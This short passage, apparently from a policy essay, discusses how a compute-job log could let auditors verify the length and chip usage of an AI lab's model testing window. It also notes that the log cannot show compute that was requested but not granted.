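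Dean and Larsen's log could help with both. It records the model, chip type and time of each job, so an auditor could work out when a model's tests began and ended and how many chip-hours they used. Dean and Larsen suggest using the same records to verify that a lab delays internal use of a new model. A lab could publish the length of the test window alongside its compute shares with little extra work.

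However, the log lists only jobs that ran. If the evaluation team asked for 134 chips and received 100, an auditor would see 100 busy chips and no sign of a shortage. The lab would also have to record each request, when the team made it, and how many chips the team received.
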